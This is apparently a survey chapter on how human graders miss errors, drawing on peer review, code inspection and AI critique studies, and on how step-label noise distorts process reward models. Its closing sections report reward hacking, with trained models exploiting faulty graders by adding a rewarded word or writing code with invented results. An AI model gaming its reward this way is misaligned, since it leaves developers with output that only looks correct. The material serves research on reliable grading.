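McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in code. People inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had just found it. CriticGPT then learned from people's comparisons of different critiques. On code with naturally occurring errors, graders preferred the models' critiques to people's 63% of the time. The models also caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code.

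The models sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject correct code. Contractors working with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent problems than the model did alone and caught about as many bugs. In this study, the humans mainly removed false alarms rather than finding errors the model had missed. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so the exact rates are out of date.

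### Advice that people trust too much

People may defer to an AI critique instead of checking it, and *Human-AI Complementarity* shows that this depends on what the critique contains. Jain and colleagues tested different forms of AI help on sentences their AI fact-checker was unsure about. Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and quotations improved their accuracy where the AI was right and did not reduce it where the AI was wrong.

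The equivalent in step grading might be for the tool to state a theorem's conditions or test a formula with numbers, and let the grader decide. For a false trigonometric identity, the tool could show that the two sides differ at a particular angle. No one seems to have tested whether this works better than telling the grader that the step is wrong.

As raters became more skilled, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and assistance that steered them towards a verdict became harmful. A short trial could therefore be misleading about how AI assistance affects people who grade for months.

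Jain and colleagues also used AI to decide which sentences people should rate. The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, more often than the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving people just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing them the search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. This approach depends on the model being less confident when it is likely to be wrong. Step graders could use the same approach, but people would never see the steps that the model graded wrongly with high confidence.

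### Planted errors in AI ratings

*EduPanel* directly measures how often experts notice bad AI advice. The 12 experts first rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects of quality. They then saw an AI judge's ratings and reasons, stated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own ratings. Dong and colleagues had changed some of the AI ratings by at least two points. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its ratings.

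Experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors, where catching one meant clearly disagreeing with the altered rating. They also disagreed with 10% of the AI ratings that were about right. They caught larger errors more often, with 29% of two-point errors caught and 55% of four-point errors. They also caught undeserved praise more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%). If the same is true of step grading, graders may often fail to reject an AI's false alarms, but judging a video is more subjective than checking a calculation.

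Experts usually didn't adopt a bad AI rating, even when they failed to object to it. They revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI's rating contained a planted error, and 17% of those revisions moved towards the false rating. They may have resisted because they had already committed to their own ratings. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to decide before seeing it.

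On ratings that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's advice. No comparison group rated the videos twice without AI, so some of this improvement may come from rating them a second time. The researcher who set the correct ratings had also seen the AI's comments. When error was measured against various combinations of the experts' own original ratings instead, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points.

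Agreement between the experts also rose, from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 to 0.50. Dong and colleagues treat this as separate evidence that the AI helped experts judge more consistently. But experts who all move towards the same AI rating will agree more even if that rating is wrong, so the higher alpha doesn't show that they became more accurate.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives a small example of this concern. Four people rated a research paper using the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original conference ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is far too little to establish an effect, and the critique may have helped people reach a fairer rating. But if a shared critique does draw graders together, their labels are no longer independent, and there is less reason to have several graders. A project can avoid this by collecting each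 grader's labels before showing anyone the critique, and keeping both the original and the revised labels.

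## Error detection by referees of mathematics and inspectors of software

Mathematicians refereed proofs and programmers inspected code long before anyone graded a language model's steps. They have much the same task as graders, which is to find a few errors in work that is mostly sound. When researchers planted errors in medical papers, journal reviewers missed most of them. No one seems to have run such a trial with mathematical referees, so what we know about them comes from surveys, interviews and mistakes found after publication.

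### What a mathematical referee checks

A mathematics journal usually asks just one referee to check whether a paper is correct. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on interviews with 87 journal editors and on 100 referees' reports. The editors said that checking a paper takes about eight to ten hours on average, and some had spent 50 hours on one. They considered it wasteful for two people to do this. At leading journals, senior mathematicians first give a quick opinion on whether the result is important, and a less famous colleague then checks the proofs.

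The American Mathematical Society's guidelines require a referee to be "reasonably convinced" that the paper is accurate. This is weaker than requiring the referee to certify each line, and editors disagree about how much checking it involves. For *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) sent a questionnaire to 27 editors, and 13 replied. Six thought the referee should check all the proofs in detail, five thought checking some of them was enough, and two didn't choose an option. On average, the editors estimated that only 52% of referees do a good job of checking correctness, though this figure reflects the impressions of a few people rather than a measured detection rate.

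Most referees work out the structure of the argument, decide where the difficulty must be and read that part closely, rather than reading the whole paper line by line. One mathematician told Greiffenhagen about opening a 70-page paper at page 37, because earlier work on the problem had shown where the hard part would be. Another read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and "simply believed" the rest because it was plausible.

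This is a sensible way for an expert to spend ten hours, but it makes refereeing an imperfect model for step grading. A referee's approval means the paper is probably right as a whole. A step grader who worked the same way would approve many steps without checking them.

Referees also consider who the author is. Editors told Greiffenhagen that a mathematician with a good record gets a lighter check than a recent PhD student, at least when writing on a familiar subject. In the experiment in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (Davies, Miller and Infante, 2021), nine mathematicians judged six arguments supposedly written by colleagues or students. Their verdicts on identical arguments changed with the supposed author.

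According to the editors, referees rarely find a mistake that destroys a result. That could be because few papers contain such mistakes or because referees miss them, and we can't tell which from interviews. More often, a referee reports a gap, a step they can't follow. The author then supplies the missing argument or, occasionally, discovers that there isn't one.

The best-known case of a referee finding an error is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Nick Katz, one of the referees, kept emailing Wiles questions about the details. Wiles answered most of them easily, but he couldn't give a satisfactory justification for one point, which exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had missed it while listening to Wiles lecture on the proof. Step graders usually have no author to question, so they have to decide alone whether a gap hides an error.

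Referees can also learn from questioning the author that an objection was mistaken. One referee in Greiffenhagen's collection wrote in a second report, "I'm not sure why I objected to this proof before!" Some doubts never get resolved. One mathematician and a colleague spent several weeks on a paper they both believed was wrong, but did not find the mistake.

Journals normally use one referee, so Geist and colleagues had to use conferences to measure how well referees agreed on whether to accept, revise or reject a paper. Kappa was 0.78 for one mathematics conference and between 0.20 and 0.56 for seven conferences in theoretical computer science. It averaged 0.13 for two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences.

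These figures don't show that mathematical referees are better at finding errors. A recommendation also depends on how interesting the paper is, and two referees who both overlook an error will agree. Löwe, one of the three researchers, has since argued that agreement between referees can't show whether mathematical knowledge is more secure than knowledge in other fields.

### Errors that survived for years

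Voevodsky (2014), in *Univalent Foundations*, described a mistake in a paper he wrote in 1992–93. Several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work, but none noticed the mistake. In 1999–2000 he lectured on the material while the mathematician Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma was false as stated. A weaker lemma was enough for all the applications, and he published the correction in 2006.

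Voevodsky thought this happened because people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct.

In a second case, Carlos Simpson argued in 1998 that the main result of a 1989 paper by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov could not be true, but he couldn't say which step was wrong. Other mathematicians therefore didn't know whether the mistake was in the paper or in Simpson's argument. They stopped using the result, but no one challenged Voevodsky or Kapranov about it, and Voevodsky believed it until 2013. Step graders face a milder version of this problem when a final answer is wrong but every step looks right.

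In a third case, Andrei Suslin found a mistake in a 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch soon after it appeared. The new proof replaced a single paragraph with 30 pages of difficult argument, which shows that a step can look routine and still require most of the work in a proof.

We can't calculate a miss rate from such stories, because nobody knows how many errors remain undiscovered. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that people usually find mistakes when they try to use a result, and that the person who finds them is often the author. Errors in papers that nobody uses may never be found.

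A trial with planted errors would avoid this problem. The earlier research that Greiffenhagen reviews consists of surveys, interviews and a study of historical referee reports, and none of it involved sending referees a proof with known mistakes. Such a trial would take a lot of referees' time, at eight to ten hours per report, and it would have to use unfamiliar results, since a specialist might recognise an altered proof.

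### Planted errors in medical papers

Medical journals have tested reviewers with deliberately flawed papers, a kind of trial that mathematics lacks. Godlee and colleagues (1998) inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that a journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed this number.

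The larger trial, at the *BMJ*, also tested training. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers about clinical trials. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a one-day workshop, another received exercises to do alone, and a third had no training. The table gives the average number of major errors each group found in the other two papers.

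| Training | Second paper | Third paper, some months later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.13 of 9 (24%) | 2.71 of 9 (30%) |
| Exercises to do alone | 3.14 of 9 (35%) | 3.37 of 9 (37%) |
| One-day workshop | 2.96 of 9 (33%) | 3.18 of 9 (35%) |

Training helped reviewers find about one more error in the second paper. By the third, the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for initial performance. The early gain may be slightly overestimated, because reviewers who had not used the exercises may have been more likely to drop out. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review that combines this trial with three others, found that training did not improve reviewers' reports, though its estimate is imprecise.

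A further analysis of the *BMJ* data, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. They most often noticed biased randomisation, an unfair method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

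The fact that reviewers miss about 70% of errors doesn't imply that step graders miss as many, because a reviewer writes a free-form report and doesn't have to judge every sentence. Schroter and colleagues point out that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn the paper. Graders who must label every step can't stop early in this way, whereas those who label only the first error are supposed to stop once they find it.

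The *BMJ* reviewers were also looking for a different kind of error, flaws in a study's design and reporting that they could not confirm by calculation. They spent about two hours on a paper with 14 planted errors. A step grader usually has less to read and can redo the algebra, but may have to look for a single error without knowing whether there is one.

The result on training probably transfers better. A day of training produced a small gain that may not have lasted, so projects that train graders once should retest them some months later. This is still an inference from medicine. Training on a narrow skill, such as checking a theorem's conditions, might work better than general advice on reviewing.

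Another medical trial bears on the worry that a correct final answer makes graders less critical. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (European Association of Science Editors, 2010) describes how Emerson and colleagues sent 210 reviewers one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version where the treatment made no difference, and gave the identical methods a higher score in the version where it worked.

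This is evidence that a welcome conclusion can make people less alert to errors, which the experiments on AI monitors could only suggest. The comparison isn't exact because, unlike a positive medical result, which is merely attractive, a correct final answer does make an error less likely.

None of these results show how often reviewers objected to sound work. Godlee and colleagues and the *BMJ* team both counted the planted errors that reviewers noticed, so a reviewer who complained about everything would have scored well.

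### Reading code for known faults

Software companies have long used people to find errors before a program runs. The standard method comes from Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). Members of a small team study the code separately, then go through it at a meeting. Each has a defined role, and a moderator records the errors by type so that the team can see which kinds recur. Fagan reported substantial gains in quality and productivity.

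Companies often judge an inspection by comparing the errors it found with those that testing and customers found later. This makes inspections look better than they are. If an inspection finds 40 errors and later testing finds 10, the apparent detection rate is 80%, but if another 10 remain undetected, the true rate is 67%. Experiments with known errors don't have this problem.

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, ran one of the most careful early experiments, which they published in a journal two years later. They recruited 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students. Four short programs contained 34 known faults, some from the original programmers and some that the researchers had added. Each participant examined three programs, using a different method for each:

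- code reading, in which the participant works out what each part of the program does, combines the parts and compares the result with the specification
- functional testing, in which the participant runs the program on inputs chosen from the specification
- structural testing, in which the participant chooses inputs that make every statement in the program run

Professionals found 1.24 more faults per program by reading code than by using the other two methods, a difference of 16 percentage points. They also found about 1.5 more faults per hour by reading. This is a strong result for reading, since the professionals normally relied on functional testing and the code had no comments. Students did no better by reading than by functional testing.

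Which method worked best also depended on the type of fault. Code readers were best at finding interface faults, where one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another, and functional testers were best at finding control faults, where the program takes the wrong branch. Both groups found more omissions than structural testers did, and 44% of the structural testers found no omissions in a program that contained some.

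The result for omissions makes sense, because tests designed to run every line of code are unlikely to reveal that a line is missing. Code readers and functional testers worked from a description of what the program should do. Step graders might catch more omitted cases if they listed the cases a proof has to cover before reading it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The most advanced professionals, who averaged 15 years' experience, found more faults than the intermediate and junior participants, who did equally well. Across all participants, the correlation between years of experience and the number of faults found was only 0.22, so experience accounted for about 5% of the variation. Experience correlated more strongly with the number of faults found per hour, at 0.41.

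People who spent longer on a program did not find more faults, so a project can't judge graders' accuracy from how long they take. More time may still help, because the slower participants may have been the ones who were struggling.

In Basili and Selby's study, participants who ran a program reported only 70% of the faults that its output revealed. The study did not measure how often people reported faults that didn't exist, so its results can't show whether the readers who found the most faults were also the most reliable.

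Adding more inspectors may not help much. In a randomised experiment by Porter and colleagues, one, two or four reviewers from a pool of 11 experienced developers inspected each piece of code, and some pieces also went to a second team. Neither the number of reviewers nor the use of a second team significantly affected how well the inspections detected defects. One possible explanation is that reviewers tend to miss the same defects.

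### Estimating the errors nobody found

The simplest way to estimate how many errors remain is to ask the inspectors. Basili and Selby asked the professionals what percentage of a program's faults they thought they had found. Code readers' guesses had a correlation of 0.79 with the true percentages, while functional testers' guesses were unrelated to them. The code readers therefore had some sense of when they had done well, but they could still have been overconfident, because guesses that are always 20 points too high correlate perfectly with the true percentages.

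A better method compares the lists of two people who worked separately. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. Suppose that one inspector finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second inspector found six of the first one's 12 errors, which suggests a detection rate of 50%. If the 10 errors on the second list are half of the total, there are 20:

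estimated total = errors found by the first × errors found by the second ÷ errors found by both

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the inspectors have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about four remain. The inspectors have to write their lists before they discuss the work, since a conversation would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

With numbers this small, the estimate is very uncertain. If the inspectors had shared five errors instead of six, it would be 24 errors, with seven still unseen. With seven shared errors, it would be about 17, with two unseen.

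False alarms can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose two reports on each list are false, and no false report appears on both lists. The lists then contain 10 and 8 real errors, with six in common. The corrected total is 10 × 8 ÷ 6, or about 13, and the inspectors have found 12 of these, so about one remains. But if both inspectors made the same two false reports, they share four real errors. The corrected total is then 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20, and they have found 14 of these, so six remain.

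Errors that are hard for everyone cause a more serious problem. Suppose a set of 30 wrong steps has 20 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and two graders each catch 95% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. Each grader finds 21 errors on average, and about 18.5 of these are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 24, almost exactly the number the graders have found between them. They would seem to have found everything, but more than six errors remain, nearly all of them subtle.

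The opposite can happen when graders have different strengths. If one mainly checks calculations and the other mainly checks whether theorems apply, their lists of errors will overlap very little and the estimate will be too high.

### Using the estimate on step labels

The formula can work for step labels only after someone removes the false alarms. In the earlier example, two graders each catch 70% of the 50 wrong steps among 1,000 and falsely flag 3% of the correct ones. On average, each flags 63.5 steps, about 25 of which the other also flags. Applied to these unfiltered flags, the formula gives about 159 wrong steps, more than three times the true number.

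Suppose that an expert then reviews the 102 or so steps that at least one grader flagged, and correctly rejects the false alarms. Each grader is left with 35 real errors, 24.5 of them shared, and the estimate is right:

35 × 35 ÷ 24.5 = 50

The 27% figure for flawed traces in the DeepMind evaluation comes from the same formula, so it holds only if neither rater raised a false alarm.

First-error labels need a different calculation because a grader who stops at step 4 never reads step 9, so an error there doesn't count as missed. A project could use the formula to estimate the number of flawed solutions instead of individual errors, counting a flawed solution as found when a grader correctly identifies an error in it.

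Some errors in reasoning are hard for most graders to find, so it is safest to treat the estimated total as a minimum, provided the graders had similar tasks and false alarms have been removed. Planted errors provide a second estimate. If graders find 14 of 20 planted errors, their detection rate is 70%, so finding 35 natural errors would imply 50 in total. This estimate will also be too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the natural ones. Even so, if both methods suggest that many errors remain, the labels probably need more work.

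### Proof checkers as a test of human review

Some proofs are too long for referees to check with confidence. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of mathematics with extensive computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned it to 12 referees, who reported after several years that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all of the calculations. The journal published it in 2005.

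Hales then led a project to rewrite the proof for a proof checker, a program that accepts an argument only if each inference follows from stated axioms and earlier results. The project finished in 2014 and confirmed the theorem, so the referees had been right about the result. While preparing for the project, however, Hales and colleagues found and corrected errors in the published text that the referees had missed.

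In 2024, Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández were using Lean, now one of the most widely used proof checkers, to formalise a theory that much of modern number theory relies on. Lean rejected an argument based on a 1965 paper, and they found that one of the paper's lemmas was wrong. Experts soon found another way to prove the results that depended on that lemma.

These cases show that refereed work can contain errors that survive for decades, but they don't provide an error rate, because mathematicians choose to formalise results that are important or interesting, and important results have already had more scrutiny than most. Mathematicians also often improve a proof as they formalise it, so a successful formal proof shows that the theorem is true, but not that every step in the original proof was valid.

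The same distinction matters to anyone using a proof checker to produce gold labels. A formal proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every integer n would not show that a student's argument for it was sound. To label the steps of that argument, someone would have to translate each one faithfully into the checker's formal language, including the mistakes. Doing this for a random sample of solutions and comparing the results with human graders' labels would be a good test of the graders.

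Formal checking also changes what people have to review in proofs written by AI. Mathematicians have to referee a proof that a model supplies only in prose, as they did for First Proof. If the model also supplies a formal proof, the checker can verify the inferences, and people mainly have to confirm that the formal statement and definitions express the intended theorem.

This is a much shorter task, but reviewers can still make mistakes. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because the natural numbers have no negative values. Someone who overlooks this convention could approve a formal statement that means something different from the original, and a valid proof of that statement would prove the wrong theorem.

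## What a wrong step label teaches a process reward model

When a step grader misses an error, the wrong label enters the training data of a process reward model (PRM), which may then make the same mistake on every solution it scores. The pattern of the wrong labels usually matters more than their number. A PRM can still learn to rank steps correctly when graders err at random, but if they keep missing the same kind of error, it learns to approve that error.

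### What a PRM learns from random mistakes

A PRM gives each step a score s between 0 and 1 and is trained to reduce a penalty called the cross-entropy loss. The loss is −log s for a step labelled correct and −log(1 − s) for a step labelled wrong. A score of 0.99 therefore gives a loss of about 0.01 if the step is labelled correct and 4.6 if it is labelled wrong.

Take a group of steps that the PRM can't tell apart, and let r be the share that graders labelled correct. The average loss for the group is:

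−r log s − (1 − r) log(1 − s)

This is lowest when s = r. With enough data, a sufficiently flexible PRM therefore gives these steps a score equal to the share of them that graders accepted, so it learns to predict the label, which may be wrong.

To see how r depends on the graders, let q be the true probability that a step in the group is correct, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. A step can get the label "correct" in two ways. Either it is correct and the grader accepts it, with probability q(1 − f), or it is wrong and the grader misses the error, with probability (1 − q)m. Adding these gives the score that training leads towards:

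s = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)m = m + (1 − m − f)q

A step that is certainly wrong scores m, the first term, and a step that is certainly correct scores 1 − f. The factor 1 − m − f is the difference between these two scores. With m = 0.3 and f = 0.03, scores run from 0.30 to 0.97 instead of from 0 to 1.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a general version of this formula in which the error rates can differ from case to case. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) gives the version with constant rates.

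Constant error rates compress the scores but keep single steps in the right order as long as m + f is below 1, so a higher q always means a higher s. This condition is easy to meet, since a grader who labelled steps by tossing a coin would have m = f = 0.5, which sums to exactly 1. When the sum is 1, every step gets the same score, and above 1 the order reverses.

The compression also moves the cutoff between accepting and rejecting a step. With the same rates, a step that is equally likely to be right or wrong scores 0.635. A developer who accepted everything above 0.5 would accept steps with as little as a 30% chance of being correct. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) makes the same point about classifiers in general, that this kind of noise changes the best threshold but not the best ranking.

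When Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label data for smaller ones, they had noticed that it slightly favoured positive labels, so they counted a step as wrong if the PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative. They don't attribute this bias to graders missing errors.

A developer who knew both error rates could undo the compression by calculating q = (s − m) ÷ (1 − m − f), but these rates are rarely known. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic graders, repeats the rough estimate that 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong, but this figure doesn't separate misses from false alarms, so a developer can't get m and f from it.

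The result also assumes that the model is flexible enough to fit the true pattern. Menon and colleagues cite earlier work in which random label flips reduced simple linear classifiers to little better than guessing. Large language models are much more flexible, but they train on a limited number of labels.

### How random mistakes slow training

Random mistakes make the ranking harder to learn even when they leave the final ranking intact. In the example, they shrink the gap between a step that is certainly correct and one that is certainly wrong from 1 to 0.67. Detecting a gap that is a third smaller takes roughly twice as many labels if the random variation stays the same.

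*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a wrong step label affects individual training updates. Its PRMs grade reasoning about images, but the mathematics is general. Each labelled step produces a gradient, which determines how training changes the PRM's parameters. In the paper's simplified model, the gradient is the predicted probability that the step is correct minus the label (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), multiplied by φ, the list of numbers that represents the step inside the PRM.

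They calculate the average squared size of this gradient when the model already has its ideal parameters, so that it predicts q exactly. With clean labels, the result is q(1 − q)‖φ‖². If each label flips with probability η, it becomes:

[(1 − 4η)q(1 − q) + η]‖φ‖²

The table gives the part that multiplies ‖φ‖².

| True probability that the step is correct | No flips | 10% of labels flipped | 25% of labels flipped |
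|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.154 | 0.250 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.106 | 0.250 |

With clean labels, doubtful steps produce larger updates than clear ones. Flipping 10% of the labels makes the average squared update about 11 times larger for a step that is 99% certain, and at 25% the average is the same for every step. Li and colleagues conclude that noise increasingly dominates the gradients, which helps explain why adding more noisy data brings little improvement.

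Part of the extra size is systematic, though. At the ideal parameters, the updates average to zero with clean labels and to η(2q − 1)φ with flipped labels. This nonzero average pulls confident scores back towards 0.5 and produces the compression described above, but it accounts for only a small part of the extra size for the steps in the table.

The analysis rests on several assumptions:

- Each label flips independently, at one constant rate below 50%, and wrong steps are as likely to flip as correct ones.
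- A logistic model, which turns a weighted sum of the numbers in φ into a probability, can represent the true probabilities exactly.
- The formula describes gradients at the ideal parameters, not throughout training.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that real noise varies from step to step. Their labels also came from a model's repeated completions of each solution, not from people.

Human graders probably don't make both kinds of error at equal rates, since the experts in law and Lojban missed flawed sentences far more often than they flagged correct ones. With a miss rate m and a false-flag rate f, the average squared gradient is about m‖φ‖² for a certainly wrong step and f‖φ‖² for a certainly correct one. If m = 0.3 and f = 0.03, a wrong step would produce ten times as much of this disturbance as a correct one, and most datasets contain fewer wrong steps to average it out.

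### Whole solutions in the wrong order

A PRM can rank individual steps correctly and still misrank whole solutions. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying its step scores, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) still uses this rule for PRMs trained to classify steps as correct or wrong. With perfect labels and a PRM that classified every step correctly, a solution containing an error would score 0 and one without errors would score 1.

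With m = 0.3 and f = 0.03, a five-step solution with one wrong step scores 0.97⁴ × 0.30, or about 0.27. A 45-step solution with no errors scores 0.97⁴⁵, or about 0.25. The flawed solution scores higher even though the PRM gives every correct step a higher score than the wrong one. With a 3% false-alarm rate, each correct step lowers the solution's score by 3%, and over 45 steps these reductions outweigh the penalty for one real error.

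The number of extra correct steps it takes to outweigh one error depends on both rates:

| Miss rate | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 3% | False-alarm rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 230 | 76 | 22 |
| 30% | 120 | 40 | 12 |
| 50% | 69 | 23 | 7 |

Solutions in PRM800K have about eleven labels each, so their lengths probably rarely differed by 40 steps. Such differences are much more likely among the traces of reasoning models. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, a flawless trace of 456 steps would get a score of about one in a million.

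The scores can also rank solutions of equal length in the wrong order. A five-step solution might have two steps that are certainly correct and three that each have an independent 50% chance of being correct. It has a 12.5% chance of containing no error, but it scores only 0.97² × 0.635³, or about 0.24. The five-step solution that certainly contains an error scores higher, at 0.27.

Scoring a solution by its lowest step score solves the length problem in this example, since the clean 45-step solution gets 0.97 and the flawed one gets 0.30. But real PRMs don't give every correct step the same score. If 1% of correct steps get a very low score by accident, about 36% of clean 45-step solutions will contain at least one such step, compared with 5% of clean five-step solutions.

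The minimum also ignores how many steps are doubtful. A solution with five steps that are each 85% likely to be correct has a 44% chance of being sound if the steps are independent. The minimum rule still ranks it above a solution whose only doubtful step is 80% likely to be correct, while multiplying the step probabilities ranks the two correctly.

The two rules performed similarly for Lightman and colleagues, who solved 78.2% of the test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. They note that the product creates a slight bias against longer solutions. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) compares the rules on PRMs trained with PRM800K and other data. The minimum generally worked well for picking the single best solution, while the product worked well for weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer.

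Both rules assume that a step's score is the probability that the step is correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that this isn't true of PRMs trained on automatic labels like those of Li and colleagues, because those labels estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Using the last step's score worked better for these PRMs, while the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on human labels.

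Averaging the step scores has the opposite bias from multiplying them. The flawed five-step solution averages 0.84, but adding 40 correct but useless steps would raise its average to 0.96. In experiments for *ScalePRM* (2025), a model trained with a reward based partly on the average step score wrote more and more steps during training.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Random noise is the favourable case because it affects all wrong steps equally. But graders might miss 10% of arithmetic slips and 95% of steps that use a theorem when its conditions don't hold. If the PRM can distinguish these two kinds of step, it learns to score a clear arithmetic slip 0.10 and a clear misuse of a theorem 0.95.

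This can make the PRM score a wrong step above a correct one. If the same graders reject 10% of correct steps that skip some algebra, the PRM scores those steps 0.90, below the misused theorem. The two error rates add up to less than 1 for each kind of step, but that guarantees the correct order only among steps with the same error rates.

More data of the same kind doesn't help. With 100 labels for misused theorems, the share marked correct would typically be within about two percentage points of 95%, and with 10,000 it would be within about 0.2 points, so the PRM would learn the wrong score more precisely. It might even do better with less data, because it could reject a misused theorem that resembles errors graders do catch, and further labels would train it to accept such steps.

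Nor does a majority vote among graders who share the weakness.

The same overall miss rate can be harmless or harmful to a PRM, depending on which errors the graders miss. Suppose one group of graders misses 30% of every kind of error. A PRM trained on their labels can still learn to rank every step correctly. Another group might also miss 30% of errors, but only because they miss every error of one kind. A PRM trained on their labels learns to approve that entire kind of error. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) makes the general point that what a classifier learns depends on where the noise falls as well as on how much there is.

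Menon and colleagues identify a realistic kind of uneven noise that preserves the order. In their model, labelling errors become rarer as cases become clearer, and the false-alarm rate minus the miss rate does not increase as a case becomes more likely to be correct. They think it is reasonable to expect human annotators to make more mistakes on harder cases.

This is somewhat reassuring for step grading, but it doesn't apply to errors that graders consistently miss. In their model, a hard case is one where the truth is uncertain given the available information, so q is close to 0.5. A step that misuses a theorem is certainly wrong, and graders miss the error because they don't know or don't check the theorem's conditions.

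### Picking the best of many solutions

An error that graders always miss can appear in few of a model's solutions and still appear in most of the ones a developer keeps. Suppose that on a hard problem, 2% of the model's solutions are correct, 6% contain only an error of this kind, and 92% contain errors that the PRM detects. The developer samples several solutions and keeps the one with the highest score.

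| Solutions sampled | Chance of keeping a correct one if missed errors score the same as correct work | Chance if missed errors score slightly higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 14% | 10% |
| 100 | 25% | 0.2% |

In the middle column, sampling helps at first because the PRM removes the errors it recognises. The success rate then levels off at 25%, because three of every four remaining solutions are flawed. Flaws the PRM misses therefore appear in 6% of the solutions the model writes but 75% of those the developer ends up with. In the last column, more sampling eventually makes the result worse, because a larger sample almost always contains a flawed solution that the PRM ranks above all the correct ones.

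The same limit applies to sampling programs until one passes its tests, a method studied in earlier research that *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes. If wrong programs can pass, they limit what the method can achieve, however much computing power the developer uses.

Lightman and colleagues found no sign of such a decline in their PRM. Its advantage over the outcome reward model grew as they sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome reward model got slightly worse with more samples, while the PRM did not. This is good evidence that blind spots didn't dominate the PRM's choices. But they counted a chosen solution as correct if its final answer was right, so their results wouldn't reveal a preference for flawed solutions with correct answers.

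Their PRM accepted some subtle errors. In one solution, the model gave a sequence's period as 12 terms instead of 10. In another, it left out the leading zeros in the repeating part of a decimal. It isn't known whether graders had missed similar errors in the training data or the PRM failed to learn from correct labels.

### Training a model against the PRM

Reinforcement learning can make a rare error common if the error earns a high score, because it changes what the model writes, while picking the best solution only filters it. On the hard problem above, training would encourage the 6% of solutions with a missed error as strongly as the 2% that are correct.

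In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how different grading mistakes affect this kind of training. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals and added faults to the program that graded the answers. When the faults were random, the models learned more slowly but reached similar final accuracy. The same happened when the program consistently rejected correct answers in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid that format.

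Consistently accepting wrong answers did much more harm. In one experiment, the program accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about the 50th training step, almost every answer earned the reward, so the reward could do little to improve the model further.

In two others, the program accepted any output containing a specific word. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly kept doing the arithmetic and added the word at the start. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a faultless grader. When the word was "python", the model wrote code with an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

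The damage depended on how much extra reward the word earned and how often the model used it at the start. A grading fault can therefore show up rarely in the developer's initial tests and still ruin the training. These experiments put artificial faults into the grading of final answers, so they don't show how much harm would result from a PRM learning human graders' blind spots. But a PRM that always approves a certain step error gives a model the same kind of opportunity to earn undeserved reward.

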